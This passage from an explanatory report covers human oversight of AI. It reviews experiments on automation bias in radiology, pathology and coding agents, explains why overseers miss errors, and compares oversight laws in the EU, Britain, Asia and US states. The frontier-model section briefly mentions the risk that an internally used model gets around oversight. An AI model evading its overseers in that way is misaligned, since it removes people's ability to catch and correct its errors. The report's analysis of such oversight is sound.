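Radiologists often failed to catch wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

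These figures can serve as rough values of h and f. The very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 18% of the right ones, so they would improve on the AI only if it erred in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced group, the break-even point is about 50%. Neither break-even point applies directly to hospitals, because the AI was fake, its error rate was far above that of real products, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when they thought the wrong advice came from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people respond to advice from any source.

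An AI can also mislead its overseers by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much milder effect. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they move to the AI's side of a clinically important threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases of automation bias made up about 7% of all assessments. Overall, the experts did slightly worse after seeing the AI's estimates,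 although the balance would have been different with a more accurate AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised trial found that AI improved real cancer screening, although the laboratory studies might suggest it would make screening worse. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of this trial, MASAI, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 Swedish women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists without AI.

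In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90% of the examinations needed only one reader.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
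|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings to do. The data do not establish the 12% reduction that ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports for the measure in the last row, because they are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI support is not appreciably worse on this measure. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

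*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. In routine screening in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell.

The Swedish trial shows that AI can make radiologists more effective, but not whether the radiologists improved on AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a smaller trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the radiologist may have added little or nothing to detection. On this evidence, a health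 service needs a further reason to pay for a radiologist alongside AI, such as fewer false alarms or protection against a faulty update.

Sánchez suggests that whether AI helps depends on how easily a person can check its output, which would explain why it helped here and not in the diagnosis trial. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, and looking takes moments. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it also fits the experiments with software agents.

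### Supervising agents

Research on people who supervise AI agents has just begun. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most work on oversight for either using artificial checking tasks or being purely conceptual.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few controlled experiments on this question. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some did not produce any evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence.

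The value of h depends on the kind of error as much as on the person. Someone who catches every crash but misses every silent defect could look like an excellent overseer for months. The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate and mouse movements, because a person can be busy with an agent without examining its work. In their earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described checking the system at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

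*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which even experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so it is hard to persuade anyone to give them up.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three web and research agents, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, which found that the agents did better with human involvement than alone. The formula predicts this for agents that fail often. These findings are less reassuring about later agents that fail rarely and in ways that are harder to see.

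### Why overseers fail

Automation bias depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. People are therefore likely to leave more errors uncorrected when an interface lets them accept a suggestion with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it.

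Time matters most when a person has to take over from a machine. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in the United States. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. That alert came too late for the operator to save her. Under the milder time pressure of the pathology experiment, experts followed wrong advice about as often as they did without a time limit, but their estimates were further off.

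Sometimes the overseer lacks the information needed to catch an error. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily discover these error rates.

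Overseers can also lose their skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to step in when it fails. Sánchez found only one study that measured such a loss directly in medicine. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. Other changes in those months could explain some of the drop, and the study doesn't show whether it lasted. AI raised detection in randomised trials of colonoscopy, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a hospital might accept some loss of skill as long as the AI is always available.

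Finally, a person may see an error but be unable to correct it. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the causal power to fix it. Formal permission to overrule the machine is not always enough. The recruiters and bankers that Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed could choose whomever they liked but were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines.

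### Blame without power

Green argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the managers who choose an algorithm to the front-line staff who use it but have little power over it. The policies also make doubtful algorithms easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a score predicting whether defendants would reoffend was imperfect, but let judges use it in sentencing if they exercised discretion. If judges use that discretion badly, this requirement has helped introduce the score without correcting its errors.

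Doctors face a similar dilemma. Sánchez explains that they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to the greenwashing of polluting products. It argues that companies use the phrase to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does or whether that has any effect. Laws can encourage this by applying stricter rules to fully automated decisions, since a firm may then avoid those rules by adding a person. The criticism is fair where nobody can show what the person changes. But a low rate of overrides doesn't prove that oversight is a sham, though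 some official guidance comes close to treating it as proof. A perfect overseer of a system that errs in 1% of cases would agree with it 99% of the time, and telling her to disagree more often would only make her override correct decisions.

### Can better oversight be designed?

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these failures come from poor working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that developers build in pauses at important moments and design interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue, and let them practise their own skills. These proposals are sensible, but some popular remedies have done poorly in tests.

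Explanations have a weak record of helping people catch AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training has a weak record too. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

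Choosing overseers with relevant expertise looks more promising. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four used experts working in their own field, whereas several of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the subject and no stake in it. This difference may explain why the pathologists did so much better than the worst laboratory results would suggest, though the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also experts.

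The best-supported remedy is to have people review fewer, well-chosen cases. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases and can flag the most doubtful tenth of its outputs, which contains 70% of its errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is then 7%. If an overseer who corrects 60% of errors (h) and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs (f) reviews only the flagged cases, total errors fall from 1% to about 0.8%. Reviewing everything would take ten times the work and raise total errors to 2.4%.

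The Swedish trial used a similar principle, giving most of its second readings to the riskiest examinations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI agents that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at signalling which results to doubt, a difference that a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

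The danger is errors that the system doesn't mark. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withholds its prediction when it is unsure. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians missed more cases of disease. The silent AI in the eye-tracking experiment had a similar effect. Selective review therefore also needs a way to find errors in unmarked cases, such as checking a random sample of them. The Swedish programme had such a check, because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

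An organisation can also test its overseers by planting known errors in their queue and counting how many they catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because passing a test made up of visible failures shows very little about whether an overseer of coding agents would catch hidden ones. The Parliament Magazine article argued that EU law should require tests of human oversight.

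Even well-chosen, well-trained overseers will miss some errors. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab concluded from the hiring experiment that organisations should monitor the overall results of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on each decision-maker. Green goes further and would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. This puts the burden on the people who can decide not to use the algorithm. But the evidence would cover only one version of the algorithm and one group of overseers. An update may change p, and h and f may change as staff get used to the tool.

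## What do national and regional laws require today?

Laws on human oversight mostly specify who the overseer is, what powers they have, and when someone affected by a decision can reach them. They rarely set a standard for how many errors the overseer must catch. There are two kinds of these laws. Product rules, such as the EU's AI Act, require people to oversee a system whether or not anyone complains. Decision rights, which come from data protection law, let people challenge decisions that a machine made about them. An employer that uses a ranking tool may have to comply with both.

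### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. When an employer uses a software company's tool to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers products that already had EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI that forms part of such a product can be high-risk too. Software that reads mammograms would normally come under Annex I. A system in Annex III can avoid the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory job, but not if it profiles people, as a tool that scores job applicants does.

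Article 14 binds the provider first. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
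- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

The law requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build the measures into the software or tell the deployer what to set up. For the ranking tool, they might include a description of the CVs it handles badly, a display of the factors behind each score, a way to move an applicant up the list, and a switch that turns off the ranking so recruiters can search by hand.

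The item on automation bias looks the weakest, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still catch few errors. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, warning the professionals had little effect.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so a person on the loop can satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver for police is odd, given how much the London police in Green's review overtrusted facial recognition.

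### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell applicants when one is helping to decide about them.

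RTR, the Austrian regulator, says that providers are responsible for the oversight tools and deployers for the people. The provider is therefore at fault if the screen hides a pattern from the overseer, and the employer, as deployer, is at fault if she has only 20 seconds per applicant. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. The "necessary support" it requires arguably includes enough time, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

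### Why the EU postponed these duties

None of these requirements binds a Berlin employer yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. An amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a delay. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum), Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation was published on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

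According to the regulation's preamble, the requirements were postponed because preparations were late. The technical standards were not ready, and providers need them because Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do but not how a designer should achieve it. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Member states had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities and procedures for assessing systems. The legislators concluded that keeping to the original date risked greatly increasing compliance costs.

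These are reasons for waiting, not objections to human oversight, and the amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. But the delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Employers that used it would be exempt from Article 26 as well.

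How many will do so depends on what counts as a significant change, since companies update this kind of software often. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems are not significantly changed.

Two smaller amendments also affect oversight. The Act used to require firms to do what they could to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Firms now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement that overseers be competent, but only for high-risk systems. The second amendment moves AI in industrial machinery to the EU's separate machinery rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU instructed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to those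 rules, including on human oversight, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The right to a human decision under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so for now its Article 22 gives a rejected applicant in Berlin more protection than the AI Act does. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

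The contract exception is wider than it sounds. European data protection authorities give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. If it cannot practically draw up a shortlist without first using software to remove irrelevant applications, the automated sifting may count as necessary. A firm with 40 applicants would struggle to make that argument.

The word "solely" in Article 22 has caused the most trouble, because a firm could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells scores to banks. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a score that ranks job applicants could count as the decision if recruiters nearly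 always follow it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package on data rules. The new text would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would add that the exception for decisions necessary for a contract can apply even if a human could have made the decision. An employer with many applicants would no longer face the objection that its recruiters could have read the applications themselves. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal gives up a prohibition with limited exceptions. Supporters in industry regard it as a clarification. The two versions differ little on paper, but a prohibition puts the burden on the employer to justify deciding without a human.

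Member states removed the change in their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a common position on the package on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and must then negotiate with the Council. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime, and either side could still reopen the question.

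### Britain's looser version

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. The new articles allow significant automated decisions by default, if the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

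The British text is clearer than the European one about what counts as a solely automated decision. A decision qualifies if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The rules therefore still apply to an employer whose recruiter clicks through a list without reading it. The employers that told the ICO that their tools merely supported decisions may have been making solely automated decisions without offering the safeguards.

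### South Korea, China and Japan

South Korea has both a product rule and a decision right. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, loan screening and recruitment. Businesses that develop such AI, or provide products or services with it, must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and have people manage and supervise the system. Civic groups have objected that an employer, bank or hospital that only uses a tool it bought counts as a "user" and so does not have these duties. If so, the organizations that deal directly with applicants have the fewest duties. The EU, by contrast, places a separate set of duties on employers that use such AI.

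Since March 2024, South Korea's data protection law has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them and, in some cases, refuse it. If they refuse, the organisation must drop the decision or remake it with a person involved. People can't refuse a decision based on consent, a contract or a specific law, so they may be entitled only to an explanation.

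Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, similarly lets people demand an explanation if an automated decision has a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law doesn't specify what the human who takes over must know or do. Article 24 applies to any type of software, so it covers an AI agent that rejects an applicant by itself as well as a simple scoring formula. Organisations must assess the effects on people before they start making automated decisions.

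Chinese regulators also require human intervention for purposes, such as state media policy, that have little to do with the person affected. Their 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to give staff ways to intervene in trending lists and home pages, so that these present content in line with "mainstream" values. A draft on human-like chatbots, published in December 2025, is closer to the European idea of oversight because it called for a person to take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide.

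Japan's AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, sets up a national strategy, asks businesses to cooperate with it, and lets the government investigate problems and give advice. It imposes no fines and does not require businesses to assign an overseer. Official guidelines recommend human involvement where it is appropriate, but a firm can ignore them without breaking the law. Japan's privacy law has no equivalent of Article 22.

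### Colorado's rewritten law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI, but the law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and that it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

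The old law resembled the AI Act. It would have made companies run risk management programmes and take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a duty that the replacement drops, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The replacement mostly gives people rights concerning decisions made about them. A company must tell people before it uses an automated tool for a consequential decision about them, such as whether to hire them, and must explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human review and reconsider the decision.

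EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the law for exempting many industries that are likely to use such tools. It also objects that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and those rules could determine how thorough a review has to be.

The Colorado law applies more broadly than the GDPR or the British Act in one respect. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, which National Law Review describes as playing a meaningful role, even if a person makes the final decision. An employer therefore can't avoid the law just by having a recruiter make the final choice.

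### California and the federal gap

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision technology must comply with the rules on that technology by 1 January 2027. Those rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in hiring, lending, housing, education and health care. A business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

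This is the most precise definition of a human in the loop in any of these laws, and it would exclude an employee who approves everything without reading it. A business without such a reviewer must generally tell people about the technology and let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. Hiring tools are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they only assess ability to do the job, work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill that would have required human review when employers rely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers.

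The United States has no general federal statute on human oversight of AI. Federal discrimination law applies to employers whatever tools they use, and lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but neither rule requires a person to check an AI's decision. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to arrange human oversight for their own "high-impact" uses of AI, but this policy doesn't bind private firms. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, though neither Congress nor a court had done so by June 2026, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026).

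### Rules for frontier models

Most of these provisions concern the use of AI, and other rules cover oversight of its development. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The July amendments did not postpone these duties. South Korea's Act also has safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

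None of these laws requires a person, rather than an AI system, to decide whether a training run goes ahead. They regulate the company and let it arrange its own supervision. A developer could let AI agents plan its next model and still comply, as long as it evaluated the model and managed the risks as the law requires.

### Dates, scope and penalties

The table compares the main laws on the use of AI. Under the EU, British and Chinese laws, the fine for a large company is the higher of the two figures.

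| Law | What brings a system under it | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk use or product | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated means | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
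| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A "high-impact" use | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | An automated decision with a major influence on someone | 1 November 2021 | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| Japan's AI promotion law | No oversight duty | 1 September 2025 | None |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A tool that materially influences a consequential decision | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
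| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision without qualified human involvement | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | About $8,000 per intentional violation |

The Colorado figure comes from Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). It is small next to the European fines, but it applies to each violation. If a court counted each applicant separately, an employer that failed to give 1,000 applicants proper notice could owe $20 million. A Korean provider risks far less. It can be fined for a failure of supervision only if it ignores an order to correct the failure, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

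### One ranking tool in six cities

Suppose a company sells the same ranking tool to private employers in Berlin, London, Seoul, Shanghai, Tokyo and Denver. The tool scores every applicant from 0 to 100. Some employers have a recruiter look at the scores and decide. Others set the software to reject everyone below 40 without human review. The table shows what people have to do under the laws in force in December 2026 and, for Denver, those in force from 1 January 2027.

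| City | If a recruiter decides with the score in view | If the software rejects low scorers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Weigh each case herself, or Article 22 may apply anyway | Reconsider on request, if an exception allows the automated decision at all |
| London | Be meaningfully involved | Reconsider on request |
| Seoul | The provider's staff must supervise the tool | The same, and in some cases someone must redo a decision that the applicant refuses |
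| Shanghai | Explain the decision if the tool in effect made it | Explain it, and decide again if the applicant refuses the automated result |
| Tokyo | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
| Denver | Review an adverse decision on request, in some cases | The same |

If an applicant scores 35 because the tool misread a career break, her rights depend on where she applies. In Tokyo she can complain, but no AI law requires anyone to answer. In London the employer can let the software reject her, but must tell her how to reach a person who can change the result. In Berlin the employer can do this only under one of the three exceptions, so a small firm may not be able to automate the rejection at all. German labour law may also require the works council, which represents employees, to approve the selection criteria, even when AI draws them up.

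If an employer in Seoul relies on the applicant's consent, she may get an explanation but no second decision. In Shanghai, the employer cannot simply repeat the automated result once she has refused it, but nothing stops the person who takes over from glancing at the score and agreeing with it. In Denver, she can have the error about her career break corrected before anyone reconsiders her application, which may help her more than a second review of the same wrong data.

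From December 2027 the Berlin employer will also need a trained overseer with the authority to override or stop the tool, unless the tool falls under the exemption for older systems. The overseer doesn't have to wait for a complaint. She could notice across many applications that the tool marks people down for career breaks, whereas an applicant sees only her own rejection. DLA Piper advises firms to record overrides and analyse them for patterns, which would help them comply with both the AI Act and data protection law.

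### What the laws share and where they part

All of these laws except Japan's focus on decisions that matter to people, and nearly all of them give a person some power to change the outcome. Apart from the EU's rule on biometric matches, they don't require someone to approve every output, and none of them sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. A firm can therefore have the required staff, training and stop button even if its overseers make the results worse, as people did in the hotel review experiment. The closest thing to a performance standard is the word "effectively" in Article 14, and its meaning will depend largely on the delayed technical standards.

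The laws differ in when a human has to act. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants. A recruiter who spends three minutes checking each rejection needs 450 hours. If the law requires a review only on request and 3% of the rejected applicants ask for one, she needs 13.5 hours. But review on request helps only applicants who know they have the right to it and suspect a mistake. Under product rules, an overseer who looks at overall results could catch errors that no applicant would report.

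The laws also differ in whether they still apply when a firm adds a person to the process. Under the GDPR, the British Act and the Californian regulations, adding someone who is properly involved can take the firm outside the rules on automated decisions. This encourages firms to add people who have little real involvement, unless regulators test the person's role strictly. Colorado's law and the AI Act avoid this problem by continuing to apply when a human makes the final decision, but they also burden employers whose recruiters already read every application carefully.

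## What happens when jurisdictions set different requirements?

The company that sells its ranking tool in Berlin, London, Seoul, Shanghai, Tokyo and Denver faces six sets of rules. It can build one version that meets the strictest rules and sell it everywhere, sell different versions in different places, or move some of its work to a country that requires less. Governments also react to each other. Some weaken or delay strict rules for fear of losing business, and a powerful government may press others to change theirs. How far human oversight spreads without a treaty depends on which of these responses is most common.

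### One strict version for the whole world

After the EU introduced a code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, Google and Facebook applied it worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of spread the Brussels effect. It happens because firms find one strict version cheaper than several. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted Bradford's conditions for the effect and applied them to the AI Act, then still a proposal.

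| Condition | Why it matters | Siegmann and Anderljung's view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A large market served by multinational firms | Firms would rather comply than leave | The EU accounts for 5–20% of world spending on AI, and a few multinationals dominate |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Otherwise there is nothing to spread | Likely |
| The capacity to write and enforce good rules | Firms take the rules seriously, and buyers may see compliance as a mark of quality | Strong |
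| Demand that holds up | If buyers left, the market would lose its pull | Consumers will not emigrate to get different AI, but some businesses could move operations |
| A product that is costly to split | One version is then cheaper than two | Varies from one requirement to another |

The last condition matters most for human oversight. A rule about training data affects a system early in its development, so a firm that wanted a laxer version elsewhere might have to train a second model. But a firm can comply with a rule that chatbots identify themselves by changing a line of text that only Europeans see.

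Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU AI Act's requirements on documentation, risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity to spread, but they did not include human oversight in that list. They note that firms would probably have to hire more staff to extend oversight to other markets, and could often limit the necessary changes to the EU. The interface that overseers use is more likely to spread, because a vendor designs it once and has little reason to remove the override button from copies sold in Japan, though no Japanese law requires employers to pay someone to use it.

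It is unclear whether developers of hiring tools would make separate versions for jurisdictions with different requirements. Employers may want a tool tuned to the local labour market, in which case developers already make different versions. An international platform such as LinkedIn has more reason to keep a single version.

### When one version is cheaper

The following figures are invented. A recruitment company uses AI to reject applicants in many countries. Some countries require a person to check every rejection, and the others require no check. The company makes 500,000 rejections a year in the countries without the requirement. If it skips the check there, it needs a second version of its system, with separate tests and a way to determine which rules cover each applicant, which costs €600,000 a year. A reviewer costs €30 an hour.

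Let n be the number of rejections in the lax countries, c the cost of checking one, and F the yearly cost of the second version. The company saves money by applying the strict rule everywhere if

n × c < F.

| Time per check | Cost per check | Yearly cost of checks in the lax countries | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | €0.50 | €250,000 | Strict rule everywhere |
| 2 minutes | €1.00 | €500,000 | Strict rule everywhere |
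| 3 minutes | €1.50 | €750,000 | Two versions |
| 6 minutes | €3.00 | €1,500,000 | Two versions |

Two versions become cheaper than one once a check takes more than 2.4 minutes, which costs €1.20. At two minutes per check, they also become cheaper if the company grows enough to issue more than 600,000 rejections a year in the lax countries. If each check is worth €0.50 to the company, for instance because it prevents mistakes that would lose good candidates, the threshold rises to 3.4 minutes, or €1.70.

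Regulators who insist that reviewers spend three minutes on each applicant instead of one may therefore improve protection at home but end it abroad. Quick reviews spread most easily, but they may catch very little. A rule that lets reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases would do better. If they checked only the most doubtful tenth of the rejections, spending six minutes on each, the checks in the lax countries would cost €150,000, and the company would again prefer a single version.

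Cost is also a reason to oversee a model's development rather than review its individual decisions. A developer trains a model once and can sell it in a hundred countries, so evaluating it before release costs the same however many countries benefit, while the cost of reviewing decisions grows with each customer.

### Can one design satisfy every rule?

A firm that wants a single version needs a design that is legal everywhere. To find out what firms must do, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, examined over 40 regulatory documents, including EU law, American state laws, rules from China, Japan and South Korea, and voluntary frameworks. They identify a "human oversight paradox" as one of the main difficulties: requirements for human control conflict with systems built to act by themselves. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to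 a system's autonomy, and the EU may also consider autonomy when it decides what counts as high-risk.

The study only compares texts, so it includes no measure of compliance costs and no survey of whether firms had found a way to comply. It also omits Japan's AI promotion law, which was already in force. "Paradox" is too strong a word for the problem under the AI Act, because a person on the loop, who only has to watch, can satisfy most of Article 14. But even that person would find it hard to follow a fast agent that takes thousands of steps.

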